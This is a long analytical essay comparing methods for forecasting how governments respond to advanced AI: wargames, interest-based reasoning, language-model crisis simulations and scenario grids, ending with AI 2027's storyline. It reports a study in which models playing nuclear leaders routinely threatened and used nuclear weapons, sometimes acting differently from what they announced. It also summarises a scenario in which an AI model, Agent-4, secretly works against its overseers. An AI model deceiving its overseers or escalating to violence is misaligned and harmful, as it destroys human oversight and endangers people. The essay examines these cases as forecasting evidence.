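These decisions were made by players, so a further argument is needed to draw conclusions about governments from them. Some of the patterns follow partly from the rules. American nationalisation was harder than Chinese nationalisation because facilitators made the American team pass extra checks, which stood for opposition in Congress or lawsuits from the company. The designers also built the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early, so the fact that governments fell behind in most games partly reflects the designers' own view. The seating of the Chinese teams is better evidence because no rule required it.

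The results of these games are evidence about the players, most of whom had similar backgrounds. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight entirely online and none in China. Players were mostly from America and Europe and were less comfortable in Chinese roles. So when Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that China acted more consistently than America and took safety at least as seriously, they are describing how mostly Western players imagine China. Even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other.

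Players also have less to lose than the people they represent. A real president who bombs a data centre may start a war, and one who signs an unpopular treaty may lose an election, but a player faces neither risk. This could make players more aggressive than governments or more willing to compromise, and researchers cannot tell which from the games alone.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their records are weak. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the observations and co-wrote the study. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and their recollections are not independent because they regularly exchanged lessons. For most patterns, they use a word such as "often" instead of giving a count. Even a full set of counts would not provide a base rate for governments. If blocs had formed in all 43 games, we could confidently expect them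 in another game with similar players, but applying that result to Washington and Beijing would still require judgement.

An exercise is more useful for finding moves that a lone author would miss. An author writing both sides of a negotiation knows what each side is hiding, whereas players have to guess, and some of them cheat. If informed players with conflicting goals keep stealing each other's models, a writer should have a reason for leaving theft out of a scenario. Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly consider their game useful for exploring plausible futures, though they designed it mainly for teaching.

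AI 2027 used exercises in this way while it was being written. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people, whose past players include researchers at leading AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. It begins in April 2027 of the AI 2027 story, just after the theft and the arrival of the superhuman coder. Most games end with superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, Taiwan sometimes gets invaded, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. In some games, the governments hardly react and the leading company ends up with the power.

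The project's website lists approximately 25 exercises behind the scenario in one place and "more than a dozen" in another, and puts the total the team has run at over 30. These counts may be from different dates. The discrepancy would matter more if the team had published how many exercises ended in each way, because "a few" world wars out of 12 would be a much higher rate than a few out of 30.

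These games cannot show whether the theft or the superhuman coder is likely, because both have already happened when play begins. The team chose to start in April 2027 because it was the last period in the scenario that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and because major governments would consider extreme moves after that. The exercises therefore cover the part of the scenario the team was least sure about. Their results agree with Intelligence Rising on the frequency of cyberattacks, but the starting point weakens this confirmation, since players who begin with a successful theft have already learned that hacking works.

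Better evidence would come from players who hold the jobs in question. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers, industry leaders and others for disruption by advanced AI. A tally of what serving officials chose, with the rules and starting conditions, would be more useful for predicting what governments will do than another hundred games among AI researchers. Officials might behave differently in a real crisis, but they would bring knowledge of what their institutions can do.

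### Reasoning from interests and precedent

Many analysts predict what a state will do without using players to simulate its decisions. They start with the state's goals and its leaders' beliefs about AI, list the available actions, and expect the state to choose the one that serves its goals best. They often take the list of actions from a historical case, or use one to check their answer.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines the interests of America and China and sets out the mechanisms by which either might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. These mechanisms matter because a state has to turn AGI into something else, such as better weapons or faster growth, before it becomes more powerful, and that takes time and can go wrong. Leaders' decisions will depend on which of these mechanisms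 they fear a rival will use. A government worried about losing export markets might subsidise its own companies, while one that expects sudden military defeat might consider sabotage.

Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which relied on the South China Morning Post and Futurism, reports that Stokes argues Washington should start working out what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures against Chinese AI. These range from espionage to bombing data centres, which he calls the most dangerous option.

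A toy model shows why so much depends on the intelligence. Suppose a state attacks its rival's data centres if

q × r × L > C

Here *q* is the probability the state's leaders assign to the rival gaining a decisive advantage if they do not attack, and *r* is the share of that probability an attack would remove. *L* is the loss they would suffer from the rival's advantage, and *C* is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. With invented values of 0.5 for *r*, 100 for *L* and 20 for *C*, the state attacks if *q* is above 0.4. If two analysts agree about everything else, but one thinks the leaders would put *q* at 0.5 and the other thinks they would put it at 0.3, the first predicts an attack and the second predicts restraint. Neither analyst can measure *q*, which is one government's belief about what is happening inside another country's laboratories.

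The model also treats a state as a single person with consistent aims. The workshop participants saw Washington as less unified, since Congress controls the money, many officials prefer to leave technology to the market, and an election can replace the people making the decisions. A government may fail to act in its own interests because the necessary policy can't get through a committee.

Analysts who start from the same national interest can also recommend very different policies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about an all-out race, which they attribute to the expectation that the first state with AGI will gain a lasting and overwhelming advantage. Rather than restrict progress, they want to make America's AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that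 the country can survive whatever happens on the way to AGI. In the toy model, resilience lowers *L*. If *L* falls from 100 to 40, an attack is no longer justified even if the rival is certain to succeed, because 1 × 0.5 × 40 only equals the cost of 20.

Both publications advise the United States, and advice is weak evidence of what a government will do. Stokes, a former Obama administration official, shows that people with government experience discuss strikes on data centres. A scenario that includes a strike is therefore not absurd, but this doesn't establish how likely a strike is.

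Precedent is also hard to interpret. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, which suggests that rivals learn to live with a dangerous technology. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers from the same period whose individual decisions probably prevented nuclear war, which suggests that the rivals were lucky. The Cold War is a single case, and the absence of nuclear war is consistent with both interpretations.

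Counting many cases looks safer, but the answer then depends on which cases the analyst counts. The data in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* show how much. The organisers sorted their 35 American innovations into five overlapping groups, each of which resembles AIR-10 in some way, and worked out how often the government had led the project:

| Group of past innovations | Share led by the US government |
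|---|---|
| Projects costing more than 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Technologies with uses across the economy | 40% |
| Notable AI systems | 23% |

Advanced AI belongs in all five groups. When the organisers weighted the groups equally, their statistical tool gave a 59% chance of a government-led project, with an interval of 21–88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but their final forecasts still averaged only 34%. They evidently thought that current politics and the strength of private AI companies mattered more than most of the precedents. One said that the government had led relatively few technology projects since the Cold War.

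History is also a poor guide to things that have never happened. None of the 35 innovations involved nationalisation partway through, but that doesn't justify giving nationalisation a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, estimates the chance of an event that has occurred *k* times in *n* cases as (k + 1)/(n + 2). Here that is 1/37, or 2.7%, quite close to the participants' 4%. But the rule assumes that all 35 cases are equally good guides to AI, which the table gives strong reason to doubt.

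### Having language models play governments

Running an exercise with language models costs much less than running one with officials. A researcher can repeat the same crisis hundreds of times and change one detail, which would be impractical with people. Two studies from 2026 report results from such exercises.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with students at American universities who had taken part in four simulations. Three concerned the Middle East, the Arctic and the dispute between America, China and Taiwan, and the fourth a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented one country or organisation. In each round, they chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options, which instructors had graded by severity. The wildfire simulation had one round and the others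 two. The models received the same briefings and menus. The table gives the share of decisions in which each model picked the same option as the students:

| Model | First round (63 decisions) | Second round (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 54% | 33% |
| Claude | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen | 32% | 27% |
| Grok | 25% | 23% |

Solopova and colleagues conclude that models approximate human decisions at first and diverge later. In the first round, four of the models matched the students' choices clearly more often than random choice would. In the second round, all the results were about what random choice would produce, which is a match a third of the time with three options and a sixth of the time with six.

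The design may explain part of the drop. The students learned and discussed the results of the first round before making their second set of choices. The prompt told each model to decide for all the actors and both rounds in a single answer, so the models chose their second moves without knowing how the first had turned out. They may have diverged from the students because they lacked this information rather than because they reason differently about a developing crisis. The comparison also needs a human benchmark. If two groups of students playing the same country agreed only 55% of the time, Gemini's 54% would be excellent. Even perfect agreement would show only that a model can predict students, who are even further from power than the think-tank staff in a tabletop exercise.

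Solopova and colleagues found that the most common theme in the models' explanations was stability and de-escalation, which was the main argument in about a third of them. They warn that this shared emphasis may make models poor at representing governments that think in terms of power and confrontation.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) observed very different behaviour when he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with no human players. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally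 replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the choice knew.

At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude used nuclear weapons on the battlefield, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. In his main account, Payne attributes the last step in both GPT-5.2 games to the simulated accidents, although he describes it in some of his notes as the model's own choice.

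GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of the games. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference, but a forecaster who had watched only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged the model. Its opponents made this mistake, and Gemini twice predicted, based on GPT-5.2's record, that it would hold back just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

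No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so these percentages cannot be probabilities for real governments. Part of the recklessness came from the script, which gave one of the two countries a risk-tolerant leadership. Payne says that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only after they are calibrated against known patterns of human reasoning. He also cites an earlier experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between America and China.

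Both studies used versions of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The models cited stability to explain their choices when they were given the role of analysts with a menu of hybrid and diplomatic measures, but used nuclear weapons when they played leaders in a contest that one side had to win. A scenario writer could probably get either behaviour from a simulated government by changing the prompt. The models are still useful for suggesting moves or finding out which details of a set-up change the result, as the deadlines did, provided nobody reads the frequencies as forecasts.

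Researchers could calibrate the models by running them through past crises and comparing their choices with what governments did. Famous crises such as the Cuban missile crisis are unsuitable because their outcomes are in the models' training data. A fairer test would use crises that happened after a model's training data ends, but there are few of those for any given model.

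## Crossing technical and political assumptions in a grid

A scenario grid starts with a few uncertain factors and two or more possible values for each. Every combination of values is a candidate scenario. The builders discard some combinations, often most of them, and write up the rest. In a grid about AI, some factors are technical, such as whether AI can automate AI research, and others are political, such as whether America and China race. Climate researchers took this approach earlier and used computer models to check which combinations were possible.

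### The climate matrix

Future warming depends partly on physics and partly on how societies develop. Climate researchers built pathways for each separately and then crossed them. Van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2014) describe a matrix with levels of forcing on one axis and social pathways on the other. Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate, measured in watts per square metre. Carbon Brief lists five social pathways: sustainable growth and equality, a continuation of historical trends, resurgent nationalism, growing inequality, and rapid, unconstrained economic growth. Crossing these with four forcing levels gives 20 cells.

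To fill a cell, a modelling team simulates one of these societies and adds climate policies, such as a carbon tax, until emissions fall far enough to meet the cell's forcing level. The team can then compare the result with a simulation of the same society without those policies.

Some cells are unreachable. In one model, IMAGE, the society that follows historical trends could not get below 2.15 watts per square metre in 2100, even with the maximum carbon tax. The target for limiting warming to about 1.5°C is 1.9. The IMAGE team calls a target infeasible if all 64 of its runs, each with different emission settings, miss it. Other teams do so when an optimisation program finds no solution, so a cell that is impossible in one model may be possible in another. The tables in the *SSP Study Protocol* from IIASA, an Austrian research institute, distinguish cells for which a team found no solution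 from cells it never ran.

Builders of AI grids can't make this distinction as cleanly, because nobody has a comparable model of how governments respond to AI progress. They have to judge for themselves which combinations are impossible. They also usually decide at the start what governments will do, whereas climate modellers work out how much policy a target would require.

### Four AI grids

The number of combinations is the product of the number of values for each factor:

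N = n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

Three factors with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, few enough to write up in full. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. Reading these nonstop at one a minute would take more than 18 years.

Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems for the government, kept their grid to eight. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the website Kritik Bakış republished, asks three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress is uneven and stalls for a long time? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy for rivals to copy? And is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on using and imitating what others build? The essay discusses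 what America should do in every resulting world:

| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Situation for America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Alone at the frontier |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Uncontrolled spread of powerful AI |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief lead |
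| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long innovation race |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI systems abroad |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A commercial contest like the one over 5G |

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, also has eight scenarios but only two factors. The first is whether one actor leads AGI development or several race closely. The second is the geopolitical outcome: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. Pavel and colleagues chose these outcomes after reviewing the literature and interviewing 26 people, many of whom disliked the idea that America would simply win or lose. The scenarios vary very little on the technical side,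 since they all assume that AGI is possible and transformative, and the report does not cross different dates or speeds of development with the political outcomes.

The other two grids began with many more combinations than their builders could use. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. It introduces them through two factors, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several dominate, but the scenarios came from a longer list of nine factors. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, which advises British policymakers, updates an earlier set of scenarios whose builders had reduced 32 combinations to five.

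| Scenario set | Factors | Selection | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman | AI progress, ease of copying, China's strategy | All 8 combinations kept | China's strategy is fixed in each world, America's is open |
| Pavel and colleagues | Number of leading developers, geopolitical result | All 8 combinations kept | The result of their actions is fixed |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9 yes-or-no factors | 512 combinations cut to 5 scenarios with 10 endings | Rivalry and treaty are fixed, other reactions are in the story |
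| Government Office for Science | 5 factors in 2023, 6 in 2026 | 32 combinations cut to 13, then 5 | Global cooperation is fixed, British policy is left out |

### How builders discard combinations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) documents in unusual detail how it chose its factors. It began with 25 that could change major policy decisions. It dropped those that mainly influence other factors, such as a Chinese move against Taiwan, and those that mainly result from other factors, such as job losses. Of the nine that remained, two are directly about state decisions. One is whether America and China both launch national projects worth more than $10 billion to beat each other to a decisive advantage. The other is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including America, China and the EU, make a binding agreement to restrict the development of the most powerful models.

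Nine yes-or-no factors have 2⁹, or 512, combinations. CFG looked for pairs and triplets of values that did not belong together instead of judging each combination as a whole. In a larger grid of ten factors with five values each, a builder can check every pair of values in 1,125 judgements (45 pairs of factors times 25 pairs of values) instead of judging nearly ten million combinations. Ruling out one pair of values for two yes-or-no factors removes a quarter of all combinations, and ruling out one triplet removes an eighth.

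CFG describes four such rules:

| Combination removed | CFG's reason |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no reliable way to give AI its developers' goals | AI with the wrong goals is less dangerous when it is less capable |
| One developer a year ahead of all others, a narrow American lead over China, and no treaty | These cannot all be true while companies lead development |
| Powerful models that anyone can download, and no large-scale misuse | Scenarios with misuse are more relevant to policy |
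| An arms race between America and China, and no automated AI research | AI would not become urgent enough for national security |

These rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. They link automated research to the goals of AI systems and to the arms race, and allow five of the eight combinations of these three factors. They also allow seven of the eight combinations of the front-runner, the American lead and the treaty, and three of the four combinations of downloadable models and misuse. No rule affects the remaining factor, economically useful AI agents, which has two values, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. CFG then grouped similar combinations and decided which were "must-have", which left ten initial narratives. If it used no other rules, this last step, which relied on the team's judgement of which stories mattered, cut the number by a factor of 21, compared with about 2.4 for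 the rules.

A scenario's absence doesn't mean it is improbable. CFG says its rule about downloadable models left out powerful models without misuse because they were less relevant, not because they were unlikely. Its shorthand for the rule is also reversed, and would remove the misuse it meant to keep. CFG's list of factors calls the American lead narrow if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Read literally, this includes a world in which a Chinese developer is more than a year ahead of everybody, which the rule about front-runners removes. That world is unlikely on present evidence, but it is not contradictory, and American and European governments would want a plan for it.

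CFG's rule about arms races is a forecast of state behaviour, because it removes every race without automated research and so effectively sets P(race given no automated research) to zero. China is racing in two of Sullivan and Feldman's four worlds without superintelligence, so they disagree with CFG or at least use different definitions. Governments might well race because they expect automated research that never arrives. CFG's rule excludes this mistake, although states often prepare for threats that never appear.

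Yes-or-no factors also don't record the order of events. A race that starts before automated research and one that starts afterwards have the same values in the grid. CFG added the order later by drafting each scenario year by year.

The Government Office for Science relied more on outside judgement. Its original 2023 project involved over 70 experts. The team gave each of five factors two extreme values, making 32 combinations. They then tested each value against every other to remove combinations that were implausible or incoherent. Experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the five they considered most diverse and informative. This is a sensible way to choose material for workshops, but it can exclude a likely future because it resembles another on the list.

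For the 2026 edition, the office separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it, making six factors in total, and scored each from 1 to 5. These scores allow 15,625 combinations, but the office used them to describe five scenarios. Many of the themes came from the earlier set. The office added an economic boom in which people keep control of most tasks, to balance the risks with more opportunities. Scenario builders who need stricter reasons for discarding combinations can use formal consistency tests, such as cross-impact balance.

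### What crossing makes easier

Labelling the assumptions about technology and governments separately lets readers see which one they dispute. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that people who disagree about AI policy should first work out which world each has in mind. Someone who wants to spend heavily on the most advanced models and someone who wants to sell American AI abroad may agree about what to do in World One and World Seven, and disagree only about which world to expect.

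Separate labels also let users replace one half of a scenario and keep the other. The Government Office for Science puts its capability trajectories in one annex and its evidence on the uncertain factors in another, and it encourages departments to use the trajectories in their own, more specific scenarios. A health department could keep the account of what AI can do in 2030 and write its own account of hospitals and regulators. The scores are easy to misread, though, because a capability score of 1, the lowest for 2030, still means AI that is substantially better than today's.

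CFG's Diplomacy and Arms Race scenarios come close to a controlled comparison. In both, the computing power of the largest training run initially grows 3.25-fold a year, and progress in automating AI research is the same until 2027. After that, a major AI incident slows development in Diplomacy, while a state-backed training run speeds it up in Arms Race. A reader can therefore attribute most of the difference between the scenarios to politics, which would be hard if one had also started with better algorithms.

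The political assumptions in CFG's scenarios changed several times without a change in the technical ones. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but expert reviewers suggested that rivals might settle into a long, cautious standoff, so CFG wrote an ending for each. The 2024 American election, one of the original 25 factors, was decided before the project finished. When Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open models, CFG gave its Take-off scenario an ending with more widely distributed AI development.

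### Governments as settings

The grid is convenient because it fixes state behaviour in advance, but real governments both react to AI progress and affect it.

Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that China's decision to race will depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up, which are their other two factors. In World Two, America reaches superintelligence while China is not racing, but Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" once that happens. World Two may therefore last only until America reaches superintelligence. A policy for that world, such as slowing down to improve safety, would need to work in World One as well.

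American policy also affects the factors. Strict export controls, for example, make it harder for China to catch up, which changes the conditions Washington is choosing a policy for. The essay treats these effects as real but marginal. The effect could be large for chip exports, since American controls have limited China's access to chips for years.

A technical score can also have a political cause. In two of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI capability gets the lowest score, 1, and progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, the reasons are limited computing power, poor data for specialised work and the limits of current AI designs. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes computing power scarce. If a user replaced the conflict with peace, AI capability in Open Frontier should improve, but the user couldn't tell from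 the score alone that it needed changing.

The office has a good reason for leaving out British policy, since a scenario that already contained successful British regulation could not be used to test whether Britain needs regulation. Leaving out the policy under test works best when that policy has little influence on the rest of the scenario. A British department planning retraining for office workers can treat the progress of AI as given, but an American official considering a ban on large training runs can't, because the ban would immediately change the capability path. The omission also makes the scenarios a poor guide to how much harm to expect, since a British government facing the disruption in Open Frontier would presumably respond. The office says that better futures are possible with the right intervention.

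Pavel and colleagues face a harder problem because one of their factors is an outcome. They admit that their two factors are not fully independent. Government decisions affect how many actors can develop AGI, and the number of actors affects which government gains. An official can't use a scenario in which export controls strengthen America to judge whether they would, because that scenario had to end with a stronger America.

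The scenarios by Pavel and colleagues are more useful when read as lists of what would have to be true for each to happen. They borrow from assumption-based planning, a RAND method that identifies the assumptions a plan depends on and the signs that one is failing. In their most hopeful scenario, several countries develop AGI and a coalition of democracies takes the lead. For this to happen, America has to keep its advantage in research and talent, and its companies and government have to adopt AGI quickly. They add a conditional forecast that does not fit in the grid itself. If AGI did not make money for private developers, the American government would probably have to invest much more.

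CFG puts more reactions into its stories. In Decentralised Mayhem, one of the two endings of its slow-progress scenario, researchers remove the safeguards from a powerful open model in December 2027, and hackers use the model to attack companies and local governments. America, the EU and China then ban the open publication of large models, and NATO expands its cyber defence centre. This sequence is plausible, but CFG chose it, and another team could take the same settings and have the three governments blame each other and pass nothing.

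### Why builders leave out probabilities

None of the four sets gives a probability for each scenario. CFG considered this but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to appreciate each future and the decisions that could lead there. The Government Office for Science left likelihoods out of scope. It argues that more data or calculation can't resolve deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for their impact, since even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable.

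There is also a practical reason not to assign probabilities, which the builders do not mention. Covering N combinations takes N − 1 separate numbers, since the probabilities must sum to 1. Sullivan and Feldman would need seven, and CFG would need 511 for its full grid. Three and nine would be enough if the factors were independent, but they are not. CFG's rules, for example, exclude a race without automated research, and two outcomes that are each possible but never occur together can't be independent.

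Probabilities are unnecessary for some purposes. If a hospital's plan for cyberattacks fails in one plausible future and a cheap change would fix it, the hospital should make the change without debating whether that future has a 10% or a 30% chance. Sullivan and Feldman similarly find that computing power, energy and research talent are valuable in most of their worlds.

Readers who are given no probabilities may infer them from the number of scenarios. AI progress slows in two of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios and in one of CFG's five, and AI never reaches superintelligence in four of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds. A reader who gave every scenario equal weight would put the chance of disappointing progress at 40%, 20% or 50%, respectively. The figures differ because the builders divided up the possibilities differently, and none of them intended these percentages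 as forecasts.

A set of scenarios can also leave out a possibility entirely. In the Government Office for Science's only scenario where AI takes off, America and China are in an arms race. None of its scenarios combines take-off with close international cooperation, which is what someone drafting a treaty would most want to examine.

Scenario builders who avoid probabilities still make judgements about likelihood. The Government Office for Science expects a few large companies to continue dominating the most advanced AI until 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, which gets the highest score for distribution, many companies and countries compete at that level. The office evidently considers this part of the scenario unlikely, but a department using it can't tell whether that means 5% or 35%. CFG likewise calls futures without major disruption "unlikely".

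Sullivan and Feldman want governments to estimate how likely each world is. They recommend that officials choose the world they consider most likely, test each policy against it, and prepare for the most dangerous worlds even if those are less likely. Intelligence agencies would watch for changes in the pace of AI progress, the speed of copying and Chinese investment, and update these estimates.

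In the grid, World One and World Two both have superintelligence that is hard to copy, and differ only in that China races in World One. If, for example, there is a 90% chance that China would race in those circumstances, World One is nine times as likely as World Two. An official could then reasonably spend much less time on World Two, although it takes up as much of the grid as World One.

For many decisions, a rough estimate is enough. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as America could enforce them. In World Seven, they think controls would bring less benefit and might even hurt America's effort to spread its own systems. Let *p* be the probability that copying is hard, *G* the average gain from tighter controls if it is, and *L* the average loss if it is easy. Tightening is worthwhile if

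p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as p > L / (G + L). If the gain is three times the loss, the threshold is 0.25. Two officials who put *p* at 0.4 and 0.8 disagree strongly about the future of AI, but both should tighten the controls.

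## Writing one storyline in which each half changes the other

A grid fixes government behaviour in advance, whereas in a single storyline governments can react to AI progress, and their reactions can speed it up or slow it down. AI 2027 takes this second approach, which required deciding, for each period, what each government would know, what it would do, and how that would affect the next AI model.

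### From first draft to two endings

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They did this many times, according to the PDF edition. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technology. The authors say they were not aiming for any particular ending. In the one they reached, America and China race to build superintelligence, which kills nearly everyone in 2030.

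They then went back to October 2027 and wrote a more hopeful ending from there. That month, OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4, the company's best model, is secretly working against them, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and humanity does not survive. In the slowdown ending, two members switch sides, so the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and humanity survives.

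The authors wrote the race ending by asking at each step what was most plausible, and the slowdown ending by asking what would be most likely to leave humans in control. Even if slowing down at this point would work only one time in ten, they would still have written about that one time, because they had already settled how the story should end. Readers therefore can't compare the endings to learn how much a vote to slow down would help. The slowdown ending isn't a recommendation either. The authors prefer the vote to slow down, but they reject many of the other choices in both branches.

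### One turn of the loop

The story measures how much AI helps with research by a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and more computing power accounts for the other half. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, overall progress speeds up by a factor of roughly

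(m + 1) / 2

where m is the multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast as normal, which the authors round to 5.

The table shows how the main numbers change over the story. DeepCent is a fictional company that leads China's AI effort, and its lag is the time since OpenBrain was at DeepCent's current level.

| Date in the story | Share of the world's AI computing power | Research multiplier | DeepCent's lag |
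|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China 12% | OpenBrain 1.5 (early 2026) | 6 months |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain has twice as much as DeepCent | OpenBrain 3 | Shrinks with the theft |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain 20%, all American companies 70%, China 10% | OpenBrain 25, DeepCent 10 | 2 months |
| October 2027, before the vote | No new figures | OpenBrain 50 (September) | 2 months |
| Late 2027, race ending | No new figures | OpenBrain 1,000 by December | 3 months in November |
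| November 2027, slowdown ending | OpenBrain 50% | OpenBrain 20 | Shrinking |

China reacts first. Hawks in the Communist Party warn the General Secretary about America's progress, and he pools the country's AI research under DeepCent. The figure for China's computing power comes from a forecast of chip supplies, in which China has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 AI chips in mid-2025. Over the next year it adds 450,000 by smuggling, 800,000 from Huawei and 250,000 through legal imports. The General Secretary's change of heart and the six-month lag are both judgements. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model only a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but AI 2027 assumes that OpenAI had already had something similar internally for a few months.

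Pooling gives DeepCent almost half of China's AI computing power. It also brings many of the chips together at one site beside a nuclear power plant, where the state can cut them off from outside networks. This helps keep the damage small in February 2027, when the American President retaliates for the theft of Agent-2 with cyberattacks on DeepCent.

Dean supplied the technical argument that the theft could happen. He rated a company's defences by which attackers they would have a 95% chance of stopping from stealing a model within two months. He expected the leading American company to be able to stop criminal gangs by early 2027, but not a major state's intelligence agencies. In the story, the thieves copy Agent-2 in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours, which gives DeepCent a model that can triple the speed of algorithmic research.

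The theft changes American policy. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and the company closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so stealing Agent-3 the same way would take over three months. Employees need security clearances, and some who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or access because officials fear they might leak. Dean estimated that even a top-priority government effort would need about a year to reach the highest level of security. Meanwhile, one spy keeps passing secrets to Beijing until August.

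By then DeepCent is two months behind, which is consistent with OpenBrain's multiplier being 10 in June and DeepCent's being 10 in August. But the same lag in months means a larger gap in algorithms when the multiplier is higher. In mid-2026, six months at a multiplier of 1.5 amounted to about nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. Between June and August 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25. If it averages 17.5, two months amount to 35 months of ordinary progress. The lag has fallen by two-thirds while the gap in algorithms has nearly quadrupled, so American officials correctly see a rival two months away while Chinese officials correctly see one pulling out of reach.

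Fear of losing this lead dominates the argument in October. The safety researchers want to stop using Agent-4, and their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. Without the theft, the argument might have gone differently. If DeepCent had still been six months behind in August, it would have been at OpenBrain's February level, with a multiplier of 3 instead of 10. The committee could then have paused Agent-4 for a couple of months without losing the lead.

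In "AI 2027", the decision whether to keep using Agent-4 affects how fast AI capability grows. In the race ending, Agent-4 designs its own successor, and OpenBrain's lead grows to three months. China offers major concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in readable English, and the multiplier on the speed of AI research falls from 70 to 20. To protect the lead, the President effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's computing power from twice China's to five times China's, which makes up for some of the lost speed.

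The authors credit their tabletop exercises only in general terms, for making them think concretely and improving their sense of the strategic landscape. A reader can trace the scenario's computing power to a forecast, but can't tell whether the refusal of the treaty came from players in the exercises or from the authors themselves.

### How much the models contributed

AI 2027 comes with five research supplements. Co-author Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that they turn it from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". But in an online discussion, one critic claimed that the supplements had not generated the story in any meaningful sense. Another participant compared the timelines model to a rough estimate that someone makes in the middle of a blog post to check that an idea isn't crazy.

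Kokotajlo rejected the first description. He called the second somewhat accurate, but thought it undersold the work. The team had written the story and the supplements in parallel, editing each in light of the other for months. After comparing memories with Lifland, he described the role of each supplement:

| Supplement | Role in the story |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The authors put its results directly into the story, beginning with a first version in early 2024 |
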